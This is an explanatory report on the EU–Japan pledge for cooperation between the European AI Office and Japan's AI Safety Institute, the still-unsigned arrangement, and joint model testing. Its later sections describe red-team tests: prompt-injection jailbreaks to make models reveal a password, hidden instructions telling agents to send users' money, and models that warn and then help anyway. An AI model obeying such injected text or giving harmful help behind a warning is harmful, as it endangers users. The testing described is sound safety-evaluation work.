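# The EU–Japan pledge of cooperation between the European AI Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute

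## The pledge of April 2024 and the two bodies it names

On 30 April 2024 the European Union and Japan pledged cooperation between two new government bodies for artificial intelligence (AI): the European AI Office, a department of the European Commission, and Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). The cooperation was to be based on an administrative arrangement, a written understanding between two administrations, which officials had not yet written. When ministers returned to the document in May 2025 and May 2026, it was still unsigned.

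The pledge is one sentence in the *Joint Statement* (2024) of the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council, the roughly yearly meeting at which the Commission and Japanese ministers steer the EU–Japan Digital Partnership. The two sides signed that partnership at their 28th summit in May 2022, according to Kroet's Euronews report, *EU-Japan to cooperate on AI, data flows*. Connected Automated Driving's *EU-Japan Partnership for digital transformation* (2024) summarises the partnership's aims as joint research on new technologies, common positions and some convergence of rules. The Council first met in Tokyo on 3 July 2023. The April 2024 meeting, in Brussels, was its second.

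A joint statement of the Council is a political commitment, not a treaty, and some commitments in this one are firmer than others. At the first meeting, the two sides signed memoranda on submarine cables and semiconductors, and in Brussels they signed another on digital identities. AI was eighth on a list of ten items, and they signed nothing on it. Under the semiconductor item, they wrote that they "are also preparing" an administrative arrangement on the transparency of public subsidies, while they described the AI arrangement only as "future".

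### The Hiroshima AI Process

Most of the AI paragraph concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. In December 2023 they agreed on a policy framework with two main texts, a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Both are voluntary. Japan then sought support outside the G7, launching a Friends Group of sympathetic countries in May 2024. A reporting framework followed in 2025, through which developers publish how they apply the code. Nineteen companies had joined it by 26 May 2025, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's slides about itself, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026).

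The process gave the two sides a text that both had already accepted, while their domestic rules were diverging. The EU was about to adopt a binding AI Act. Japan had no AI statute, and the one it passed in 2025 serves mostly to promote the technology. According to One Asia Lawyers' *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026), a newsletter on Japanese AI law, the statute has 28 articles, only one of which in substance addresses companies, and it contains no penalties.

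### The AI Office and J-AISI

The AI Office is a regulator that also does scientific work and promotes the use of AI, while J-AISI studies how to evaluate AI safety and writes guidance. The table compares them as of 2026. The staff figures for the AI Office come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026), and those for J-AISI come from *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan by Japan's Cabinet Office for strengthening the institute.

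| | AI Office | J-AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | January 2024, by a Commission decision | February 2024, on the prime minister's instruction |
| Legal basis | The Commission decision; its powers come from the EU AI Act | No statute of its own; government strategies and plans |
| Host | The Commission's directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology | Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency |
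| Staff | 71 in the two units for compliance and for the risks of advanced models (August 2026) | 31, some of whom also hold posts elsewhere (April 2026) |
| Powers over companies | Can demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines | None of compulsion |

On the day of the pledge, the AI Office had none of the powers in the last row. The AI Act was not yet law, and the Office was still recruiting for its first technical posts. The Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and are used to build products such as chatbots, began to apply in August 2025. The Office has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026, and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

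The AI Office's remit also grew when an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The law made the Office the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities still supervise most other AI systems. For scientific support, the Office can turn to a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, whose work includes model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

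It is doubtful that the Office has enough staff for all this. Politis reports that the Commission expects about 40 more posts in the two units during 2027. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Counts of the current staff vary depending on what they include. The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) put the AI Office at about 90 people in an overview of June 2025, and at about 60 in its annual report the following March, the *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026).

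J-AISI is smaller and has a more complicated structure. The government founded it after Prime Minister Fumio Kishida called for such a body in December 2023, and it was the world's third AI safety institute, after the British and American ones. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research or technical organisations take part. Its secretariat is in the IPA, which changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency in 2026. In its annual report, J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and complains of layered governance and of information-management rules that differ between participants. The differing rules matter because J-AISI is supposed to exchange information with a foreign regulator.

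The Cabinet Office's draft plan of April 2026 says that J-AISI lacks the research staff and resources to build its own evaluation tools or carry out evaluations, and so has produced only guides for companies. J-AISI's annual report, however, says that the institute "developed" an evaluation tool and released it as open-source software in September 2025. The Cabinet Office also mentions a tool of this sort, but says that contractors such as the electronics company NEC built it and J-AISI published it under its own name. The two accounts are compatible, and the Cabinet Office's gives a better idea of what J-AISI could contribute to joint work on its own.

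Japan plans to expand its AI Safety Institute (J-AISI). In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi asked for a staff of 200, on the British model, and the government set aside ¥8.8 billion in a supplementary budget. The Cabinet Office plans slower growth, to 60 people in the 2026 fiscal year and 100 by fiscal 2028. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that a revised national AI plan, which the cabinet adopted on 14 July 2026, calls for work with foreign government agencies and AI developers against cyberattacks. The Cabinet Office's outline of that plan, *第Ⅱ期人工知能基本計画（案）（概要）*, lists strengthening J-AISI under international coordination.

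None of these plans would make J-AISI a regulator. Under the Cabinet Office's draft, it would give technical support to government investigations under the 2025 law and test companies' models through agreements with them, such as the memorandum it signed with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025. In its July 2026 overview, the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) still defines its role as supporting public and private initiatives. Any arrangement between the two bodies would therefore pair the AI Office, a regulator that can order a company to open its files, with an institute that relies on companies' consent.

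### The AI paragraph, clause by clause

The two sides welcome both bodies and then say they are "committed to future collaboration between the organisations", "on the basis of a future ...". The collaboration therefore depends on a document that did not exist, and the clause does not specify what it would consist of. The pledge binds the EU and Japan rather than the two bodies, but this matters little because the people who made it were in a position to carry it out. Thierry Breton, who co-chaired the meeting, was the commissioner responsible for the department that houses the AI Office. His Japanese counterparts included the minister for digital transformation and a parliamentary vice-minister of the economy ministry, whose administrations oversee J-AISI's host.

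Of everything in the paragraph, this clause is the easiest to check later. Either the two administrations sign an arrangement or they do not.

The two sides also pledge to speed up the Hiroshima AI Process's outreach beyond the G7, including at a ministerial meeting of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, on 2 and 3 May. Outsiders can check this commitment too. The Friends Group was formed that month and had 56 participating countries and regions by April 2026, according to the Cabinet Office. But the outreach was a G7 effort led by Japan, so the group's growth is poor evidence of joint action by the EU and Japan, and no evidence about the AI Office and J-AISI.

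The two sides also promise to share "updated information" about Japanese and EU organisations that support the code of conduct, and to "encourage their commitment" to it. The wording is slightly circular, since these organisations already support the code. The sharing is also hard to verify. Anyone can count the companies in the public reporting framework, but the public can't see what officials send each other unless someone discloses it.

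The last commitment is to "foster interoperability" between the two systems of AI governance, which means making it easier for a company that follows one set of rules to satisfy the other. As a first step the two sides will share information on their frameworks, and they name one from each side:

- The AI Pact is a Commission scheme in which companies volunteer to follow key provisions of the AI Act before these become binding.
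- The AI Guidelines for Business are Japan's unified guidance for developers, providers and users of AI. Two ministries published the first version on 19 April 2024, eleven days before the Council met. J-AISI helps to run the study group that updates them, and the latest version, 1.2, dates from March 2026.

The AI Pact and the Japanese guidelines are both voluntary, but a company that joins the Pact is preparing for legal obligations that will bind it if it sells in the EU. The Japanese guidelines have no such law behind them.

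Sharing information is a modest first step towards interoperability, and J-AISI was already doing more with the United States. On the day of the Brussels meeting, it released the first part of a joint "crosswalk", a comparison of the Japanese guidelines with the AI risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. A second part followed in September 2024. Both parts are published, so companies can use them and critics can examine them. The EU and Japan did not promise to produce such a document, and one meeting or an exchange of emails would have fulfilled their pledge.

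The paragraph sets no deadline for the arrangement. The closest thing to one is the joint statement's final item, which plans the next Council meeting for 2025 in Tokyo, where ministers could ask about progress. The paragraph also does not mention joint evaluations of AI models, common test methods or access to each other's results. The two bodies have since taken part in joint testing through the International Network, a group of government AI safety bodies formed in November 2024, but the April 2024 statement did not require this.

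### Japanese companies and the AI Pact

Two other texts from the same days describe the AI commitments differently. Six days before the meeting, Kroet reported on minutes by telecom attachés, the national diplomats in Brussels who prepare digital policy. In the minutes, the first step towards interoperability was to encourage Japanese companies to take part in the AI Pact. The joint statement also mentions a first step, but that step is for the two sides to share information, and the Japanese guidelines appear alongside the Pact.

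The encouragement for Japanese companies to join the AI Pact reappeared on the day of the meeting in the Commission's press release, which the EU-Japan Centre republished as *EU and Japan advance joint work on digital identity, semiconductors, artificial intelligence* (2024), but this time it came from the EU alone. No published source explains the change. Most likely, Japan did not want to endorse a sentence that steered its companies towards early compliance with a foreign law, so the Commission made the appeal by itself. Alternatively, the minutes may have recorded only the European side's wishes. Either way, Japan did not agree in the joint statement to recruit companies for the AI Pact, so a low number of Japanese members would not be a broken promise.

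The three texts also describe cooperation between the two bodies differently. According to the minutes, the EU and Japan would "announce a cooperation" between the bodies. The press release refers to an "intention to enhance cooperation", which suggests that some cooperation was already under way, and does not mention the administrative arrangement. Only the joint statement says that this document had to come before the cooperation.

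## The promised arrangement in 2025 and 2026

When the Digital Partnership Council met again in Tokyo on 12 May 2025, ministers had no AI arrangement to sign. In the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the third meeting* (2025), they committed to "working towards signing an Administrative Arrangement for further cooperation on AI". A year later in Brussels, they committed to signing the arrangement, which by then had a new name and a wider subject. As of early December 2026, there was still no public evidence that they had signed it.

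### The wording from May 2025 to May 2026

The 2025 wording is a little stronger than that of 2024, which referred only to a "future" arrangement. "Working towards signing" suggests that officials were drafting a text or were about to. But the 2025 pledge is vaguer about who would cooperate. It is about AI in general, and the statement does not mention the AI Office or J-AISI, whose collaboration was the subject of the 2024 pledge.

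The ministers may have left out the parties' names for brevity, since the whole AI paragraph is two sentences long. But in the section on online platforms, they made the same promise about a different document and named the parties as the Japan Fair Trade Commission and two directorates-general of the European Commission. Perhaps they had not yet settled who would sign the AI arrangement. The omission does not necessarily mean that the AI Office and J-AISI had dropped out of the plan.

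The paragraph's other sentence is about advancing the Hiroshima AI Process and exchanging information on international AI governance. It omits the 2024 promise to foster interoperability.

EU and Japanese leaders met in Tokyo ten weeks later, on 23 July 2025. Their main text, the *Japan-EU Summit 2025 Joint Statement* (2025), mentions AI once, in a long list of fields in which cooperation is growing. The attachment on deliverables, published with the *Joint statement following the EU-Japan Summit 2025* (2025), has a digital chapter in which the leaders called for more compatible policies on AI and in other fields, and for more companies to join the Hiroshima AI Process. They welcomed the results of the May meeting in general terms and did not mention an AI arrangement.

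Michael McGrath, the EU's justice commissioner, said in Tokyo on 17 September 2025 that the AI Office was exploring an administrative arrangement with J-AISI (Sakamaki, 2025, *EU aims to strengthen cooperation with Japan on AI, digital regulations*). This is the clearest public evidence that the Commission still had an agreement between the two bodies in mind more than 16 months after the pledge. The word "exploring" is only weak evidence of how far the work had got, because it comes from a reporter's paraphrase and McGrath was not the commissioner in charge of the AI Office. Taken literally, it is weaker than "working towards signing" and would mean that drafting had not got far.

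A think-tank paper from the following month, *EU-Japan Digital Partnership* (Csernatoni and Pejsova, 2025), is far more specific. It reports that work was under way on an arrangement that would establish data-sharing protocols, joint venues for setting standards and channels for responding to crises. None of these substantial commitments is in the joint statement, and the only source the paper cites for the arrangement is the Japanese economy ministry's announcement of the May meeting. The paper also mistakes the Japanese-led Hiroshima AI Process for an EU initiative. For these reasons, its list is weak evidence of what was in any draft.

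By spring 2026 the document had become a "cooperation arrangement". On 17 April the secretariat of the Council of the European Union sent national delegations a draft statement for the coming meeting with Japan. This draft, the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), commits the two sides to "concluding" a cooperation arrangement on "AI research and innovation and AI safety". The final version, the EU-Japan Digital Partnership Council's *Joint Statement of the fourth meeting* (2026), dated 5 May, replaces "concluding" with "signing". The rest of the AI passage is identical, and neither version mentions the AI Office or J-AISI.

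The change from "concluding" to "signing" probably means nothing. "Signing" is slightly more specific, because two administrations can also conclude an understanding by exchanging letters. But the Commission's press release on the day of the meeting, which the EU-Japan Centre republished as *EU and Japan accelerate cooperation on AI, data, quantum and chips* (2026), still used "conclude".

The two sides had not signed the arrangement, although the final sentence, in which they "reaffirmed their shared commitment" to trustworthy AI "as well as signing" the arrangement, could also be read to mean that they had. The press release describes a commitment to conclude it, and Pisonero Hernández's report for the news service Agence Europe, *EU and Japan seek to strengthen cooperation on data exchange, AI, semiconductors*, likewise refers to a future agreement on AI safety.

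The new name looks just as unimportant. In May 2025 ministers were also working towards an "administrative arrangement" on digital competition, which the leaders called a "cooperation arrangement" when they welcomed its signing that July. The AI document seems to have been renamed in the same way. Dropping the words "working towards" matters slightly more, because ministers now promised that the arrangement would be signed, though they still set no date.

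The only substantive change is the addition of research and innovation, which Commission officials had signalled the previous autumn. The EU-Japan Centre's slides *Future Prospects for the EU-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025) include the aim of "Moving beyond AI safety towards AI innovation cooperation" and list robotics and links between supercomputers as topics to explore. The slides are from a seminar on 15 October 2025, where Olivier Bringer, who heads the international unit in the AI Office's parent directorate-general, spoke about the same plans. The seminar's summary, the EU-Japan Centre's *Towards a New Dimension of EU-Japan Digital Partnership* (2025), also covers a talk by Marco Canton of Fujitsu, who chairs a committee of a Japanese business association in Europe. Canton's ideas for strengthening the partnership included arrangements between J-AISI and "its EU counterparts". So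 at least one industry representative still wanted the narrower agreement of 2024 while the Commission was considering broader cooperation.

The rest of the 2026 AI passage is longer than its predecessor and mostly about other things. The two sides would:

- seek common positions in forums such as the United Nations, and encourage more governments and companies to support the Hiroshima principles;
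- exchange experience of using AI in public administration;
- cooperate on AI summits, including a possible one in Japan.

On regulation, the two sides acknowledged the importance of cooperating more closely "to enhance mutual understanding of governance frameworks". This is a weaker commitment than their 2024 promise to foster interoperability, although the chapter's introduction mentions aligning frameworks. They did not assign any of these tasks to the AI Office or J-AISI by name.

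### Signing status in December 2026

As far as public sources show, the two sides had not signed the AI arrangement by early December 2026. The evidence is good up to the summer and thinner after that.

Japan AISI's *活動(International)*, the institute's online list of international activities, included no arrangement with the EU on 2 August 2026. The institute had updated the list since the Brussels meeting, as the newest entry was a memorandum with OpenAI signed on 29 May. The list includes items as minor as side events and a blog post, so it would be odd to leave out the institute's first formal agreement with the EU, though a ministry might conceivably sign on Japan's behalf and announce it elsewhere.

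*How the EU cooperates its way into the global AI race* (Blablová, Němečková and colleagues, 18 November 2026) surveys the EU's AI partnerships with twelve countries. Its summary places the EU's work with Japan under the Digital Partnership and mentions no signed AI arrangement. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the same passage describes Singapore in the same way, with which the EU does have a signed AI arrangement.

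The lack of any announcement is stronger evidence, because both sides publicise such documents quickly. Japan's communications ministry announced an arrangement on online platforms two days after signing it in May, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *Signing of the Agreement for the Association of the Government of Japan* (2026) on the day in July when Japan signed up to the EU's research programme. A search of news coverage up to early December found no equivalent for AI. The search could have missed a brief mention in a leaders' statement, so the arrangement is best described as not publicly known to have been signed. The Council next meets in Tokyo in 2027, but officials could sign the arrangement before then, as they signed the competition arrangement between two meetings.

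### What the EU and Japan did sign

The partnership has produced several comparable documents since April 2024, and they came faster.

| Subject | What ministers had promised | Signed | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency of semiconductor subsidies | April 2024: "preparing" an arrangement | May 2024 | EU and Japan |
| Digital competition | May 2025: "working towards signing" | Between 12 May and 23 July 2025 | Two Commission directorates-general and the Japan Fair Trade Commission |
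| Online platforms | May 2025: further discussions, with no arrangement mentioned | 5 May 2026 | One Commission directorate-general and Japan's communications ministry |
| AI | April 2024: a "future" arrangement | No signature made public by early December 2026 | Named in 2024 only |

In the semiconductor case, "preparing" meant that a signature was weeks away. The AI arrangement compares less favourably with the one on digital competition. In May 2025 ministers said they were "working towards signing" both, but within about ten weeks they had signed only the one on digital competition. The phrase evidently covered documents at very different stages.

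The platforms arrangement was signed ahead of the AI one, although no earlier joint statement had promised it. According to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Signing of a Cooperation Arrangement* (2026), two senior officials signed it on the day of the Brussels meeting, with their ministers present. The European signatory was Roberto Viola, whose directorate-general includes the AI Office. Under this modest arrangement, the two sides exchange information on how platforms explain their content moderation, how they report on it, and how they handle complaints about illegal material. An AI arrangement could be equally short and still fulfil the pledge.

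### What an AI arrangement could contain

The AI Office's existing agreement with Singapore is the best guide to what the arrangement with Japan might contain. In November 2024, less than seven months after the pledge to Japan, the Commission's services and Singapore's digital ministry signed an administrative arrangement to start cooperation between the AI Office and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to EU Reporter's *EU and Singapore strengthen co-operation on AI safety*. It covers information exchange, joint model testing, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), technical standards and research.

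All five could go into a Japanese version. Information exchange is the easiest, and the two sides have promised some form of it in every joint statement since 2024. Benchmarks would suit J-AISI, which has signed memoranda on them with two American developers. Research would fit the wider scope of 2026. Standards would also fit, since the two sides' standards organisations are already building closer ties. Joint testing is more difficult because J-AISI is short of research staff, although both sides have already done some through the International Network.

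In the arrangement with Singapore, a ministry and the Commission's services signed on behalf of the institute and the office that would do the work. If Japan followed this model, a ministry might sign for J-AISI, and the institute's lack of a statute need not be an obstacle.

J-AISI can sign agreements itself. It signed its first memorandum with a developer, Anthropic, on 29 October 2025, according to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025). The two agreed to exchange information on how companies can evaluate the capabilities, limits and risks of their models, and to explore tools and benchmarks that would work internationally. The memorandum with OpenAI of 29 May 2026 adds cybersecurity and industry-specific safety, according to Japan AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました* (2026). Neither published summary mentions access to models for testing. A similar agreement with the AI Office, limited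 to evaluation methods, would commit J-AISI only to things it has already agreed to do with a company.

### Possible reasons for the delay

Neither the joint statements nor the coverage of them gives a reason for the delay. The following explanation is an inference from the dates and from comparable agreements.

One candidate is that the AI Office is a regulator and J-AISI is not, whereas the competition and platforms arrangements both pair authorities that enforce similar laws and can learn from each other's cases. Companies might also be less open with J-AISI if they thought that what they told it could reach the AI Office, which can fine them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offer general-purpose models in the EU. *Looking ahead*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's analysis of possible work between the AI Office and the British institute, lists a similar difference among its considerations,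 since the Office is a regulator and the British institute handles companies' proprietary information. It still concludes that the two have a range of ways to work together.

Singapore is the stronger counterexample. Its institute is a university research centre that regulates nobody, yet the arrangement with the AI Office was ready within months. The mismatch may well limit what J-AISI could pass on about individual companies, but it does not explain why there is no document at all.

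Officials may also be reluctant to promise exchanges of sensitive test results, because the EU and Japan began formal negotiations on an agreement to protect shared classified information only in 2025, and information rules differ within J-AISI. But an arrangement between the AI Office and J-AISI could exclude such results, and no source connects the negotiations on it to those on classified information.

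Ministers changed on both sides, but the changes explain little. Henna Virkkunen had replaced Thierry Breton as the EU co-chair by May 2025. All three Japanese co-chairs in May 2026 were different from those of the year before, and Japan had three prime ministers between the pledge and the Brussels meeting. New ministers can slow a negotiation, but the same turnover did not prevent the signing of the other arrangements, and officials rather than ministers signed the platforms document.

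Perhaps the International Network made a bilateral agreement seem unnecessary, since the EU and Japan can already test models together there. Other members have not reasoned this way. The EU and Singapore signed their arrangement in the month the Network was formed, and members continued to make bilateral agreements in 2026:

- Australia and the United Kingdom signed a memorandum on sharing expertise about AI risks and testing, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). The Australian institute was still being set up at the time.
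- The Canadian and South Korean institutes signed one in July, as Khan (2026), in *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*, reported.
- Britain and Canada renewed their partnership in October, with plans to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

J-AISI works bilaterally with another Network member, the South Korean institute. The two held their first joint technical workshop on 8 and 9 October 2026, with 30 participants, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介*. So Network membership does not generally stop members from working in pairs. It could still have made the EU–Japan document less urgent, because the two sides did not need the document to begin testing together.

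The widening scope is the best-supported explanation, at least for the later part of the delay. In September 2025 McGrath described an arrangement between two bodies. In October the Commission wanted to move beyond safety, and by the following April the draft also covered research and innovation. Adding a subject to a text usually means consulting more departments. The Cabinet Office was the Japanese party to the letter of intent on quantum research that the EU and Japan signed in May 2025. J-AISI could hardly commit Japan to joint research programmes alone.

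This does not explain the first year and a half, before there was any firm sign of the wider plan. The causation could also run the other way, if officials added research to make a stalled safety agreement more attractive. In either case, the EU and Japan could keep their 2026 promise without fully honouring the original pledge, by signing a document between the Commission and a Japanese ministry that is mostly about research and leaves the AI Office and J-AISI with no agreed way of working together.

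## Joint tests and exchanges of information since 2024

The AI Office and J-AISI have worked together without an arrangement, but public sources show them doing so only in larger groups. Most of this work took place in the International Network, whose members jointly tested AI models in 2024 and 2025. Exchanges of information between the two are harder to trace, and the few on record also involved other governments or went through third parties.

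### The International Network

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its mission statement lists four areas of work: research, testing, guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. The AI Office represents the EU. France has its own seat, and its institute, rather than the AI Office, handled the French-language part of the joint tests.

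In June 2025 the United States chaired the Network and Britain ran its secretariat, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute. The members met in Vancouver the following month and agreed to carry on despite their governments' diverging approaches to AI, according to Yoo's *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says* (2025), based on an interview with the head of the South Korean institute. Some members opposed a proposal to change the group's name.

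The group changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still had the same ten members when they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). No public source reports a change since then.

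### Who did what in the joint tests

The Network ran a pilot in November 2024, a second joint testing exercise that ended in February 2025, and a third whose results came out that July. On 18 July 2025, Japan AISI announced the full reports on the second and third exercises, which appeared again as papers in January 2026. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) covers the second exercise, and *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers the third. A shorter summary of the second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025), also covers a cybersecurity strand that the full report leaves out.

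All of this work was multilateral. The table shows what the reports credit to each side.

| Exercise and strand | Led by | European Commission (AI Office) | Japan (J-AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: safeguards in ten languages | Singapore and Japan | Participant, with no separate task recorded | Translated prompts, ran tests in Japanese and graded the answers |
| Second: cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Input and analysis | Translated tasks and compared results in Japanese and English |
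| Third: fraud and data leaks | Singapore | Participant, with no separate task recorded | Graded the Japanese results and checked the English grading |
| Third: cybersecurity | United Kingdom | Ran tests, with the United Kingdom and Australia | No separate task recorded |

The AI Office and J-AISI each did their most substantial work in a strand where the other had no recorded task. Both had recorded tasks only in the cybersecurity strand of the second exercise, in which Britain ran the tests and members examined the logs with the same open-source software. This is the closest documented technical contact between the two bodies, and at least four other governments took part in it.

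The sources differ slightly on who led the language tests. The full report's summary credits Singapore alone, while the Japanese chapter and the February summary describe Japan as a joint leader. Japan's share of the work supports the second account.

### The second exercise: do safeguards hold in other languages?

Developers train and test their models' safeguards largely in English, so a model that refuses a harmful request in English might comply with it in Japanese. To check this, the testers used up to 699 prompts per language, in English and nine other languages, including Japanese, French and Korean. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions or safety rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts. One of the three source datasets, AnswerCarefully, came from Japan's National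 Institute of Informatics.

The testers gave the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two models that anyone can download. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People who knew the language also graded the answers, and the published rates use their grades where they disagreed with the third model.

On average across the languages, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model is which. Results were mostly a little worse in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where both models did better in at least one other language. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest of the five categories.

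Both models were more vulnerable to jailbreaking in Japanese than in English. The test used prompt injection, in which part of the input is written to override the model's earlier instructions, for example to make it reveal a password. Against one model, 63.7% of the 251 prompts succeeded in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Against the other, 33% succeeded in Japanese and 23% in English. On the AnswerCarefully prompts, however, the first model scored slightly higher in Japanese, at 91.7% against 89.6%, a difference of one answer out of about 48.

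### A worked example: the automated judge in Japanese

The judge and human graders disagreed in 18.9% of cases in Japanese, more often than in any other language. The Japanese chapter of Vij and colleagues gives enough detail to see how this disagreement affects a result. It covers one model's answers to 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property.

1. The judge marked 41 answers as unacceptable and the other 359 as acceptable. On its verdict alone, the model would score about 90%.
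2. Human graders marked 81 answers as unacceptable, which brings the score down to about 80%.
3. All 41 answers that the judge rejected were among the 81 that people rejected. The judge therefore raised no false alarms, but it missed 40 of the 81 bad answers, or 49%.

With the second model the judge did worse, missing 19 of 30.

Across languages, such misses often occurred because the model opened with a warning and then helped anyway. In one case, a user asked whether a lock of hair from a named man at a given address would work for a DNA test. The model explained the requirements for the sample and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human grader rejected it because it was detailed enough to seem like an endorsement of the plan.

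The Japanese team writes that the judge "shows promise" as a screening tool, which is generous. Nobody needs to recheck the answers it rejects, but somebody still has to read everything it accepts, which was 90% of the answers here. The judge raised no false alarms, but the graders could see its verdicts, which may have swayed them, and the team recommends hiding the verdicts in future. The team also reports that 62% of the outputs in this set of tests were in English, although the prompts were in Japanese, so the figures partly describe English answers.

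The report also cautions that the published results come from one run per language on two models, with few graders, and that many prompts were translations that did not suit the local setting. For instance, Canadian graders found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because the poem is out of copyright in Canada. The February summary adds that the results should not be read as a judgement on whether either model is fit for release.

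The cybersecurity strand tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks from Cybench, a public benchmark, and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This is the only strand with a recorded task for both bodies, but it has the fewest published results because the summary gives no success rates.

### The third exercise: AI agents

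The third exercise tested agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as email or web search. Seah and colleagues call it the largest exercise the Network had run.

In the strand on fraud and data leaks, two models acting as agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools to prevent real harm. Some tasks were openly malicious, and an agent passed by refusing. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent had to ignore an instruction hidden in a file or web page, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group was innocent requests that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a batch of messages when one of them contains a password.

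The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. The best categories scored below the worst ones of the previous exercise, although the models and tasks were different. Two judge models assessed the agents this time, and their ratings differed from the human graders' more often than those of the single judge model used in February. The better one differed in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. As the Japanese team had recommended, the organisers kept the judge models' ratings off the main grading sheet.

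These pass rates measure competence as well as safety. Agents failed some of the innocent tasks because they could not operate the tools, and such failures were common, at around 30% in English. Canadian graders also concluded that some agents looked safer in Farsi only because they were not capable enough to finish a harmful task, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. According to the report, a gap of two percentage points amounts to only about three tasks, and each result comes from a single run.

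The AI Office worked on the other strand as one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The three gave two downloadable models ten attempts at each of the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 easier tasks from the Intercode benchmark. They then changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the success rate.

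Few of the changes the testers tried affected the agents' results. Rewording an agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process per task, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), produced almost no extra successes. One model did worse when the testers raised its "temperature", the setting for how random its output is, but the report's detailed analysis and its closing recommendations name different models, evidently by mistake. Faulty test environments were a bigger problem. The agents ran into them on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, which may have made the models look weaker than they are.

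The limits in this strand are familiar: it covered two models with few variations, and the margins of error were wide. The software that scanned the agents' logs also produced both false positives and false negatives. These lessons are still useful to the AI Office, which may have to defend its own test results against a company it wants to fine. They are also useful to J-AISI, but it could learn them from the published report.

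### The Network's work since July 2025

No public source records a fourth joint testing exercise by early December 2026. The members have turned to writing down how tests should be done. In February 2026 they published a list of points they agreed on, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (UK AI Security Institute). One point is that evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, the subject of the strand Japan helped to lead.

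In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a fuller guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is written for independent evaluators and covers how to choose tests, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities and keep proper logs. The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France each wrote a companion article. The AI Office and J-AISI did not write one, and the public accounts do not describe what either contributed to the guide. The network's members plan more guidance, mainly on agents.

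### The promised exchange of information

In 2024 the two sides promised to tell each other about their AI frameworks and about supporters of the Hiroshima code of conduct. The first documented contact came three weeks later, at the AI summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May. J-AISI reports that it exchanged views with the EU there, but the United States, Britain, Canada and Germany were also present. The later recorded meetings that included both sides were also multilateral, and most were meetings of the Network.

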